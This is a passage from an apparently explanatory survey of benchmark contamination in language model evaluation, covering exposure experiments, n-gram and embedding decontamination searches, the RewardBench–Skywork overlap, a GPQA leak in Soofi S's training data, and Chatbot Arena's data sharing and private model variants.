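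Schaeffer and colleagues found almost the opposite. When they fine-tuned their models on MATH's official practice problems, the loss on the test fell for models with fewer than ten copies of the test in their data and rose for models with more. The heavily contaminated models learned something about new problems but also forgot memorised solutions, which raised the loss more than the learning lowered it. Kocyigit and Yildirim started from existing models with some ability in arithmetic and programming and used only five copies of each test, which may explain the difference. A rise or fall in the score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence about earlier contamination.

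### Closeness of wording

Paraphrasing had different effects in the MATH experiment and LeakScale. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, no contaminated model solved more than 0.04% of them. In LeakScale, paraphrasing hardly reduced the effect of contamination. The difference probably comes from what the models had to remember. Each LeakScale paraphrase kept the key and the four values, so a model that had learned which value went with the key could ignore the rest of the task. The MATH models had memorised long solutions, and with at most 344 million parameters they could not adapt them to a new wording.

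Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested more capable models. They use "soft contamination" for training data that contains an item with the same solution as a test item but different wording. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on half of a test's items, using either exact copies or such equivalents, then tested it on both halves. The three tests were MuSR (reasoning about stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short Python programs). Each pair of figures below gives accuracy on the half used for training, then on the other half.

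| Test | Before fine-tuning | After exact copies | After equivalent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

The MuSR figures come from the most heavily altered equivalents, and the ZebraLogic figures come from plain paraphrases. On ZebraLogic, equivalents with new order, categories and wording lowered accuracy to about 28%. Soft contamination can therefore raise a score as much as exact copies do, barely change it, or lower it, depending on the test. Olmo 3 had already been trained on about half of ZebraLogic and on equivalents of every MBPP problem, so only the MuSR experiment started with a model that was not already contaminated by the test.

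Exposure to one half of MuSR raised the score on the other half just as much. Comparing only the two halves, as Magar and Schwartz did, would have shown a difference of less than a point and missed a rise of more than 20 points. Fine-tuning on texts that resembled MuSR items only in subject had almost no effect.

It is harder to tell what the model learned. Its score on another test of detective stories did not rise, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as a sign that the improvement was narrow. But the model scored close to chance on that test throughout, so a broader improvement might not have shown up there. Training on items equivalent to those in MBPP also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Some of that gain may be ordinary learning, especially since a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked answers.

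Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They searched Olmo 3's training data and estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples were equivalent to any given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with equivalents of 125 test items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those items than versions trained on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test. Part of Olmo 3's 11-point difference arose because the clean version's score fell during training.

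The amount of exposure is realistic for a single item but less realistic for the whole test. Equivalents of MuSR items made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, although the search had found none in the real data. The result shows what would happen to a test duplicated as heavily as MBPP, but many tests may be less common in training data.

### Prompts without answers

In nearly all these experiments, the training data contained answers as well as prompts. Only a few measured the effect of exposure to prompts alone, and they found small or inconsistent effects.

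Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, pretrained 124-million-parameter models on data that included either a test's input texts alone or the texts with their answers. On SQuAD, a reading test scored by word overlap, the average score was 9.1 with clean data, 9.8 with the texts alone and 11.5 with the answers included. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy was 48.3% with clean data and 54.9% with the texts alone. This is weak evidence of a real gain, because a model that always answered "positive" would have scored 55.8%. When the test material was repeated in the training data, scores on several tests rose up to about ten copies and then fell, in some cases below those of the clean model.

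In their larger translation experiments, Kocyigit and colleagues also exposed models to test sentences without their translations. This sometimes raised scores on that test a little, but scores on a newer, uncontaminated test rose by about as much. The models apparently gained from extra text in the language rather than from familiarity with the test.

*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect when only the inputs of programming tasks were in the training data. This result is weak evidence for the small models tested, because inputs paired with answers had no significant effect on them either after full fine-tuning. It is more informative for two larger models, LLaMA and StarCoder, because paired exposure did raise their scores on writing and summarising code. But the researchers could not control what the larger models had trained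 on. They compared items from the models' training data with altered versions of the same items, and the alterations may have changed the difficulty.

Prompts from preference benchmarks often end up in training data paired with newly written completions. Spiesberger and colleagues tested a similar case by training on exact copies of test questions with Claude's worked answers, but those questions have fixed answers. None of these experiments measured the effect of new completions to open-ended requests such as the sea-salt prompt, and none trained a reward model on new preference labels for the same prompts used to test it.

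## Searching training and preference data for test prompts

In deliberate exposure experiments, researchers know which test material is in the training data. Researchers check whether a real dataset contains test material by searching it for n-grams that also appear in the test. Removing the matching text is called decontamination.

### An overlap search step by step

Suppose that a benchmark contains the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty." A developer who wants to keep it out of a training set would proceed roughly as follows:

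1. Normalise the text. Put everything in lower case and replace punctuation with spaces, so that formatting cannot hide a match. The prompt becomes "explain to a ten year old why the sea is salty", which has 11 words.
2. Split it into n-grams. With n = 8 there are four, from "explain to a ten year old why the" to "ten year old why the sea is salty".
3. Index the training set. Treat every training prompt in the same way and build a list that gives, for each 8-gram, the rows that contain it. The developer can then look up four entries instead of reading every row.
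4. Score the matches. For each row that shares an 8-gram with the test prompt, work out how many of the prompt's 11 words lie inside a shared run.
5. Set a threshold, say half the words, and remove the training rows that exceed it.

Four possible training prompts would score like this:

| Training prompt | 8-grams shared | Words covered |
|---|---|---|
| "Please explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty, in two sentences." | 4 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
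| "Explain to a ten-year-old why the ocean is salty." | 1 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." | 1 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| "How would you tell a child where the salt in seawater comes from?" | 0 of 4 | 0 of 11 |

The search removes the first three prompts and keeps the last. It should have kept the sky prompt, which is a different question with the same stock opening, and removed the seawater prompt, which is the same question in other words. Changing the threshold does not help, because the ocean and sky prompts have identical scores.

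Some searches allow a few mismatched words inside a run. With one mismatch allowed, the ocean prompt matches ten of the 11 words and the sky prompt nine, so the decision would rest on a single word. Short prompts can also be missed. "Why is the sea salty?" has only five words, so it contains no 8-gram. A smaller n would catch it but would also produce more accidental matches.

### How developers set up the search

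Developers have used different rules to identify contaminated test items. According to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI counted a test item as contaminated for GPT-3 if it shared a single n-gram with the training data, with n between 8 and 13. For GPT-4, it searched for three random 50-character strings from each item. Google required more than 70% of an item's 8-grams to match, and Meta allowed mismatched words. The contamination rates these companies published are therefore not comparable.

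The Tülu 3 developers released their search, which uses 8-grams, as a toolkit. *Tulu 3* treats a training set as contaminated if its rows overlap with more than 2% of the items in any one test, so a training set could overlap with ten items in a 500-item test and still pass. Several popular datasets exceeded this limit. The developers removed 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, because they overlapped with safety tests.

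*Optimsyn* (2026) reports using the toolkit. The toolkit runs on Elasticsearch, a search engine, and can look for a whole prompt as an exact phrase or for its n-grams. For n-grams, it reports the share of the test prompt's tokens that the matches cover. *Optimsyn* used 5-grams and a threshold of 0.3. It also ran a search by embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the exact-phrase search gave a contamination score of 0 and the embedding search gave 0.009.

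Embeddings can catch paraphrases that share no run of words. *RouteLLM* (2024), a project that trained programs on preference data to choose between chat models, used them to compare that data with its tests. It dropped any test item whose similarity to a training example reached 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. Dropping test items instead of training rows is the only option once a model is finished. *RouteLLM* also measured how close a whole benchmark lies to a dataset:

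S = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(bᵢ, dⱼ)

Here bᵢ is the embedding of test prompt i and dⱼ that of training prompt j, so S is the average similarity between each test prompt and its nearest training prompt. S can be high because prompts were copied or only because the two sets cover the same subjects. The 0.95 threshold has the same problem, since a question about why lakes are salty also has an embedding close to that of the sea-salt prompt.

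Other developers add a second check to reduce false matches. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to train medical models, flags any training row that shares an 8-gram with a test prompt, then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the row only if they differ by at most half. This keeps a long case history that shares only one phrase with a test prompt, but it would still remove the sky prompt, which differs from the sea-salt prompt in only two of 11 words.

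The search in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* requires either an exact match after normalisation or an n-gram match plus a shared specific detail, such as a quoted title or a named person. All 27 prompts it removed came from DeepWriting-20K. This rule would correctly keep the sky prompt, but it might also keep the version of the sea-salt prompt that begins with "Please", because the sea-salt prompt contains no title or name.

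Searching pretraining data is harder because there is so much more of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a tool called decon, which saves work by checking n-grams at regular intervals instead of at every position. This method can miss short prompts. The sea-salt prompt has four 8-grams, so a search that checks every fifth position could miss an exact copy. For multiple-choice tests, decon matches the full text of the answer, because a letter from A to D would match almost anything. The developers focused on the last part of pretraining, where they expected memorisation to be strongest.

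Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of MBPP problems in Olmo 3's training data. Some may have entered at stages that decon did not cover, but a search for matching strings would have missed many of them anyway.

### Judging a search by its effect on scores

With so many possible settings, researchers need a way to tell which ones find the contamination that matters. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues proposed ConTAM, the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method, which judges a search by whether the model does better on the items it flags. Its central quantity is the estimated performance gain, the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the unflagged items. If the search flags a share f of the items, this works out as

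gain = f × (score on flagged items − score on unflagged items)

Suppose a search flags 200 of 1,000 items, and the model answers 86% of those correctly and 66% of the rest. Its overall score is 70%, and the estimated gain is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

A search that misses contaminated items understates both how many there are and how much they raise the overall score. If the search had found only half of the 200, the other half would have stayed among the supposedly clean items and raised their score to 68.2%, reducing the estimated gain to 1.8 points. False matches distort the estimate less. If the search also flagged 200 harmless items with a score of 66%, the estimated gain would still be 4 points, but the developer would have discarded good test items unnecessarily.

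Singh and colleagues compared four measures of overlap on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama models and three Pythia models whose pretraining data they could search. Two of the measures add up all matching runs, one by words and the other by n-grams. A third also adds up all runs but allows mismatches. The fourth, which they devised, counts only the longest run. It consistently worked best, and in some cases it was the only one to find contamination that affected scores. The other three can count many short matches between a long test item and unrelated documents, especially if the item's author used a template, such as one that repeats "is to the left of the red ball" in a set of spatial puzzles.

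On nearly every benchmark, searches missed contaminated items if they used n above 8 or ignored n-grams that appeared only once in the training data. Larger models gained more from contamination where they still had room to improve, so the best threshold depended on the model. Singh and colleagues concluded that several prominent developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their searches missed too much of it.

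*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project to compare pretraining datasets, found overlap between training data and many tests, but a model with 7 billion parameters scored about the same on most full tests as on their unflagged items. The overlap may have been harmless, or the search, which used Meta's rule, may have left contaminated items unflagged.

ConTAM cannot show that exposure caused a gain. Well-known facts appear on more web pages than obscure ones, and questions about them are easier, so a model might do better on flagged items even if it had never seen the test. A controlled experiment can rule this out, but it requires training a second model.

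### How RewardBench was assembled

For preference benchmarks, the best-documented search concerns RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues assembled its four main sections largely from earlier tests:

| Section | Items | Sources of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval (290), MT-Bench (68) |
| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar (419), MT-Bench (37) |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest (404), Do-Not-Answer (136), new refusals data (200) |
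| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack (984), PRM800K (447) |

LLMBar tests models that act as judges, using pairs of completions in which one follows the instruction and the other only looks better. XSTest contains harmless requests that use alarming words, as well as requests that a model should refuse. HumanEvalPack is a version of HumanEval's 164 programming problems in six languages, and PRM800K is a dataset of worked mathematics solutions. Only the 200 refusal items came from a dataset still in development, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the RewardBench team worked. The other 93% of RewardBench's 2,985 items had already appeared in a public test or dataset.

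Reusing material was practical because AlpacaEval and MT-Bench already had rated completions from many models. Lambert and colleagues could pair a good completion with a bad one and have people verify the choice. For code, they paired a correct program with a version containing a bug. They also warned of contamination through AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, consists of test sets from older preference datasets and counts for half as much as each of the others. Some of its highest scorers, such as UltraRM-13B, were trained on the training portions of those datasets. This is legitimate, but it fitted them to the labellers' preferences, an advantage that other reward models lacked.

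Researchers kept building reward-model tests from public data. Malik and colleagues note that most such tests reuse prompts from downstream evaluations. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRMBench, a test built from two public preference datasets, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Preference 700K, a popular mixture for training reward models, also draws on both. Only a search could show whether MRMBench and Preference 700K share rows, because that depends on which portions of the datasets each team used.

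### Test prompts in the Skywork-Reward data

In 2024 the company Skywork AI released two reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the roughly 80,000 preference pairs on which it had trained them. The larger model took first place on the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench team then told Skywork that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, ran a script from the leaderboard's maintainers over their own data and two other preference datasets. The script looked for shared runs of 7 to 13 words:

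| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts matched | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork v0.1 (original) | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork v0.2 (cleaned) | 460 | 445 |

If each matched prompt belongs to one item, about 23% of RewardBench overlapped with the original Skywork data and about 27% with Preference 700K. Several highly ranked reward models had trained on the two older datasets, so the problem extended well beyond Skywork.

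These counts may overstate the number of copied prompts, because the script flagged a prompt for a single shared phrase, however small a part of the prompt it was. Nearly two thirds of the prompts that Skywork took from the Magpie collection concern mathematics or programming, where openings such as "write a function that takes a list of integers and returns" are common. When Liu and colleagues read the flagged prompts, they noticed no obvious difference between them and the rest.

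Almost all the flagged prompts came from Magpie Ultra, an entirely synthetic part of that collection. Its creators gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible user request, which became a prompt. A model used this way may reproduce requests it memorised during training, and the RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the flagged prompts.

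This would not require Meta to have trained on RewardBench. Some prompts in LLMBar derive from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset that Stanford researchers released in 2023. The same prompts could have reached both sides:

- Alpaca → LLMBar → RewardBench
- Alpaca → Llama 3.1 405B → Magpie Ultra → Skywork-Reward

The second path is a conjecture. Liu and colleagues write that the root cause remains unclear, and Meta has not published Llama's training data.

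To clean their dataset, Liu and colleagues removed the flagged pairs from Magpie Ultra and left the scattered matches elsewhere, which they judged benign. This eliminated 92% of the flagged training prompts, but 68% of the matched test prompts still had a match. Many of the removed pairs had evidently matched the same few test prompts, or test prompts that the remaining data also matched.

They then retrained both models on the cleaned data, and the average scores rose:

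| Model and data | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, cleaned | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, original | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, cleaned | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

If exposure had inflated the original scores, they should have fallen, and two did. The smaller model's Chat score fell by 1.1 points, or about four of the section's 358 items, and the larger model's Chat Hard score fell by 1.5 points, or about seven of 456 items.

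Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the preferences RewardBench measures. This is plausible, because the labels in Magpie did not come from RewardBench. Llama generated five completions for each prompt, and another reward model, ArmoRM, scored them. The highest-scoring completion was labeled chosen and the lowest-scoring rejected. Skywork's models therefore trained on the test prompts with new completions and ArmoRM's labels. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs in RewardBench, ArmoRM agrees with the benchmark's label only about 71% of the time.

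However, those pairs were designed to fool a judge, so ArmoRM may do better on five ordinary completions by Llama. If the explanation is right, scores on Chat Hard, which is mostly LLMBar, should also have improved after the cleaning, but they rose for one model and fell for the other. Liu and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and did not examine the removed completions or labels.

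The higher scores may have a simpler explanation. The original models trained for two full passes through the data. For the retraining, Liu and colleagues used early stopping, which means ending training according to results on a small validation set, in this case taken from the cleaned Magpie data. They do not mention early stopping for the original models. If they used it only for the retraining, the retrained models differed from the originals in two respects, and early stopping alone could have raised the scores by preventing overfitting to the training pairs.

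The differences are also small. The choice of test items gives the average a margin of error of about one point, though comparing models on the same items is somewhat more precise. When Liu and colleagues trained the larger model with other loss functions, four of them gave scores between 93.3 and 93.7, so modest changes to training move the average by about as much as decontamination did. Removing pairs can also help for reasons unrelated to contamination. A further round of quality filtering cut the dataset to 66,000 pairs and raised the larger model's score to 96.3, though Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects a better reward model or overfitting to RewardBench.

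A second retraining gives better evidence about the size of any exposure effect. This time Liu and colleagues removed every pair with a matched prompt, and the scores stayed virtually the same as with the first cleaned version. If exposure had raised the score on each matched item by ten points, removing all 673 matches would have lowered the average by about two points, which should have been visible. Removing only the 460 matches left in the first cleaned version should have lowered it by about 1.5 points. A ten-point effect is therefore unlikely, but an effect of two or three points per matched item could easily have gone unnoticed.

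Both retrained models started from chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 27B, whose own training may have included the same prompts. Cleaning the preference pairs could not undo that exposure. A better experiment would remove the matched pairs in one version and an equal number of random Magpie Ultra pairs in another, use the same stopping rule for both, and repeat each run several times. This would show how new preference labels on test prompts affect a reward model.

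### Tests mistaken for training data

Dataset compilers sometimes choose test questions as prompts. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Ganqu Cui and colleagues released in 2023, originally took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA has no separate training questions, so training on any of its questions means training on the test. UltraFeedback became a standard dataset for training chat models and reward models, and it is one of the sources of Preference 700K.

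A rise in a TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of contamination. The Tülu 3 developers trained on a cleaned subset of UltraFeedback, after removing prompts that overlapped with their tests, and their 8-billion-parameter model's score still rose from 46.8 to 56.1 during preference training. Someone who saw a similar rise in a model trained on the original UltraFeedback might have attributed the whole increase to the leaked questions.

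In July 2026, people looking through the published training data of Soofi S, an open model for German and English, found a similar mistake. The German consortium that released the model had published most of its training data, including QA-base, a collection of paraphrased questions, in both languages, from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. Training on such questions is common and breaks no rule, but QA-base also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, including the GPQA Diamond subset.

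Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, traced the error to a label. GPQA consists only of test questions, but they carry the default label "train" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it treated them as practice questions. An audit found the same error with TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks, neither of which the consortium had used to evaluate Soofi S.

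QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the last main phase of pretraining. During that phase, the GPQA Diamond score climbed steadily from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers were tracking this score and saw nothing odd, because scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Droste and colleagues conclude that slow inflation of this kind looks the same as real progress.

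Nobody has trained a version of Soofi S without the GPQA questions, so the size of the inflation is unknown. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. It led by 1.1 points on the MMLU science and mathematics questions and trailed by 0.2 points on the harder MMLU-Pro. The large lead on the one leaked science test and near ties on the others suggest that contamination produced much of the GPQA result, though chance may also have contributed because GPQA Diamond is a small test.

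The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores, removed the questions from QA-base, and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. Its software now checks each dataset against a list of portions that the original publication designated for training, and an n-gram search compares the final training data with every test. The list addresses the actual mistake, but the n-gram search might well have missed the leaked questions, because they were paraphrases and half of the collection was in German.

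### What outsiders can check

The people who found the GPQA questions needed only the files from the consortium. Project participants cited the discovery as evidence that openness works, The Decoder reports. With open data, an outsider can repeat a search with a different n or threshold, read the flagged rows to weed out stock phrases, and look for paraphrases that the developer's search could not find. Those with enough computing power can also remove the rows and retrain the model. Even Soofi S cannot be checked completely, because 1.3% of the data for its first training phase comes from a licensed newspaper archive that the consortium may not redistribute.

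The Skywork case could be checked only in part. The preference pairs were published, so anyone could match them against RewardBench, and the leaderboard's maintainers did. But Llama 3.1's training data is closed, so nobody outside Meta can say whether the model had memorised the prompts or wrote requests that resembled them.

For a closed model, a reader has to rely on whatever overlap search the developer reports, with the developer's choice of n, threshold and tests. A finding of no contamination is hard to interpret without those settings, since an 8-gram search and a search for 50-character strings can give different results on the same data. Outsiders can still test the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions slightly altering an old benchmark's questions to see whether the score drops. A drop may show that the model depends on the original wording, but it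 cannot identify the training rows responsible.

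## Chat leaderboards and tests graded by a judge model

Searching for leaked test material requires a list of test prompts. Chatbot Arena, the best-known chat leaderboard, has no fixed list because its visitors write the prompts as they go. Researchers hoped this would protect it from contamination. Other chat tests use fixed prompts and a judge model, and the models being tested can pick up the judge's preferences from their training data.

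### How votes become ratings

LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In each "battle", a visitor picks the better of two anonymous models or declares a tie.

A simple average of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, to all the votes together. The fit gives each model a strength β, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable, and then rescales it:

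rating = scale × β + starting value

On the rating scale used in chess, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 10 points to 51.4%. A model that wins half its battles against opponents rated 1300 therefore gets the same rating as one that wins 64% against opponents rated 1200. The leaderboard takes each rating's confidence interval into account when it ranks models.

Live prompts should resist contamination because nobody can train on a prompt that does not exist yet. There is also no answer key to leak, since people vote after the models have answered. But this protection weakens if new prompts resemble earlier ones, because the companies whose models take part receive the earlier prompts and can train on them.

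### Who receives the prompts

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how much Arena data each developer receives and what it is worth. Most of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They combined four sources:

| Source | Size | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Records of battles, April 2023 to January 2025 | About 1.8 million battles | Changes in the prompts over time |
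| Prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models, November 2024 to April 2025 | 197,217 single-turn conversations | Repeated prompts |
| Published leaderboards, January 2024 to April 2025 | 243 models from 42 developers | Each developer's share of the data |
| Battles run by a script, January to March 2025 | 5,864 battles | Unreleased models and how often each model appeared |

Singh and colleagues estimated, from the number of battles each developer's models had appeared in, that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

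LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that open models account for 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about how to categorize open models, since the two groups of them in *The Leaderboard Illusion* add up to 38.6%.

Every battle sends the same prompt to two models, but the estimated shares for all developers add up to 100%, so they must be shares of appearances in battles, not of prompts. If OpenAI's models were never paired with each other, its 20.4% share of appearances would mean it received about 41% of the prompts.

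A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. This is prompt-only exposure, because the developer logs the prompt and its own model's completion, but not the rival completion or the vote. Developers could also ask Arena for 20% of the data from their models' battles, including the votes. Developers that enter more models receive more prompts. When Cohere went from one unreleased variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

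### How often prompts come back

Arena removes duplicates from the datasets it publishes, so Singh and colleagues looked for repeated prompts in Cohere's logs. They counted prompts as duplicates if they were identical or if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.95. Removing duplicates shrank the data by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. The overlap between months was smaller, with 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappearing word for word in January 2025, or 9% when near-duplicates are included.

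Overlap between months is more relevant to contamination than repetition within a month, because a developer needs time to train on a prompt before it returns. Many repeats within a month may come from one person trying the same question on several pairs of models. The 9% is only a rough guide, since it is the share of December's prompts that returned in January. The share of January's battles that used a December prompt could be higher if a few popular prompts returned many times.

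Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. On a typical day, about 25% of the prompts resembled one from an earlier day. This is consistent with the 9%, because Arena used a much looser similarity threshold of 0.7 and compared each prompt with all earlier days. Fewer than 1% of the prompts appeared in popular benchmarks.

Some repeated prompts are harmless. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data, but LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how Arena thins out such prompts before it calculates ratings. Popular trick questions, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", are more of a problem because a model can memorise their short answers. Arena also found that people ask them most when a new model comes out, which is when that model is collecting its first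 votes.

As an invented example, suppose a model has trained on the prompts in 9% of its battles, and this raises its win rate in those battles from 50% to 70%. Its overall win rate rises to 51.8%, worth about 12 rating points. If it had trained on the prompts in 25% of its battles, the advantage would be about 35 points.

Old prompts also become less useful as Arena's users change. According to Singh and colleagues, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A developer that receives new prompts every month can follow such changes more closely than one that relies on occasional public releases.

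### Training on Arena data

To measure how much this access helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. All three trained for 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples. The first copy's training data included no examples from Arena battles. In the other two, Arena data replaced 30% and 70% of Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

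They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's researchers selected from its users' prompts. The judge model, GPT-4o, compared each copy's completions with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Relative gain | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
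| 0% | 23.5% | | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112.3% | 65.9% |

The 112% figure is the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% divided by the starting value, and it depends heavily on the choice of opponent. Against an opponent that the first copy beat half the time, an equal improvement on the Bradley–Terry scale would raise the win rate from 50% to 76%, a relative gain of 53%. The improvement is still large, and most of it came with the first 30% of Arena data.

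LMArena replied that the experiment shows nothing about Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a static test of 500 prompts scored by a judge model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation describes models that developers trained in their usual ways. A change in training that improves a model's scores from GPT-4o may not improve its votes from Arena's visitors equally, so LMArena is right that nobody can convert the 112% into rating points.

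More recent evidence suggests that training on Arena data can raise a live rating too. In October 2026, Arena announced that training on 5 million of its votes had lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard. That ranking comes from human votes on new prompts. However, FLUX.2-dev is an image model, not a chat model. The training also used rewards based on written criteria, so the votes may not account for all of the improvement.

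### Contamination or adaptation

The gain on ArenaHard could have two causes. The fine-tuned models may have been trained on some of the test prompts, or close copies, in the Arena data, or they may have learned what kinds of questions Arena's users ask and what good answers to them look like.

Repeated prompts alone probably cannot explain a gain of this size. If 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had close copies in the training data and the model won every comparison on them, its win rate would rise from 23.5% to 30.4% with no improvement elsewhere. If the share were 25%, the win rate would reach only 42.6%, short of the actual 49.9%. The real overlap between the training mixture and ArenaHard could be higher than either figure, but most of the gain probably comes from adaptation.

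LMArena has welcomed such adaptation, calling it "a positive thing" when data helps developers fit models to the preferences of millions of people. This view is reasonable if the rating is meant to measure how well a model serves people like Arena's visitors, because a model that has learned to answer their questions well does serve them better.

Arena's prompts are an unusual sample, though people often read the rating as a measure of general quality. Its users include many software developers, and it rejects prompts longer than 12,000 characters. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Fitting a model to such prompts can raise its rating above that of a rival that is just as useful to most people.

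Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as evidence that the gain does not carry over to other tasks. This is weak evidence, because few people would expect training on chat data to improve a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. A better comparison would use human votes on open-ended prompts from outside Arena. If the gain disappeared there, the model would have adapted specifically to Arena's users. Scoring the models separately on Arena prompts with and without a close match in the training data would show how much of the gain comes from repeated prompts.

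Unequal access is a problem in either case. If one developer has ten times as many recent Arena prompts as another, part of the difference between their ratings may come from the extra data.

A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 shows that a rating earned by an adapted model may not apply to the version people use. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to suit human preferences. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organisers said that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and published more than 2,000 battles so that people could judge for themselves.

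### Private variants and Arena's current rules

Developers can also test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the one with the highest rating. Because the ratings are noisy, the chosen version's rating tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unreleased versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

The size of this advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report different gains in different passages, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena points out that the spread of scores in the simulation was an arbitrary choice. It estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each give an advantage of about 11 points, which fades as new votes arrive.

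A rough calculation supports an estimate of about that size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 equally good variants should be about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, it should be about 25 points too high.

Cohere also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models fell between them, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may be a real difference, which new votes would not remove. LMArena regards helping developers find their best version as part of a benchmark's purpose.

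Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants in private and withdraw them. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. If those votes predate the model's release, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule is broader than the one LMArena proposed in 2025, which would have applied only to developers who tested more than ten models in parallel, but Arena no longer specifies how many new votes are enough.

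The policy also says Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. An earlier version from LMArena limited this to samples of up to 20% of the votes, but the 2026 text gives no limit. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same arrangement.

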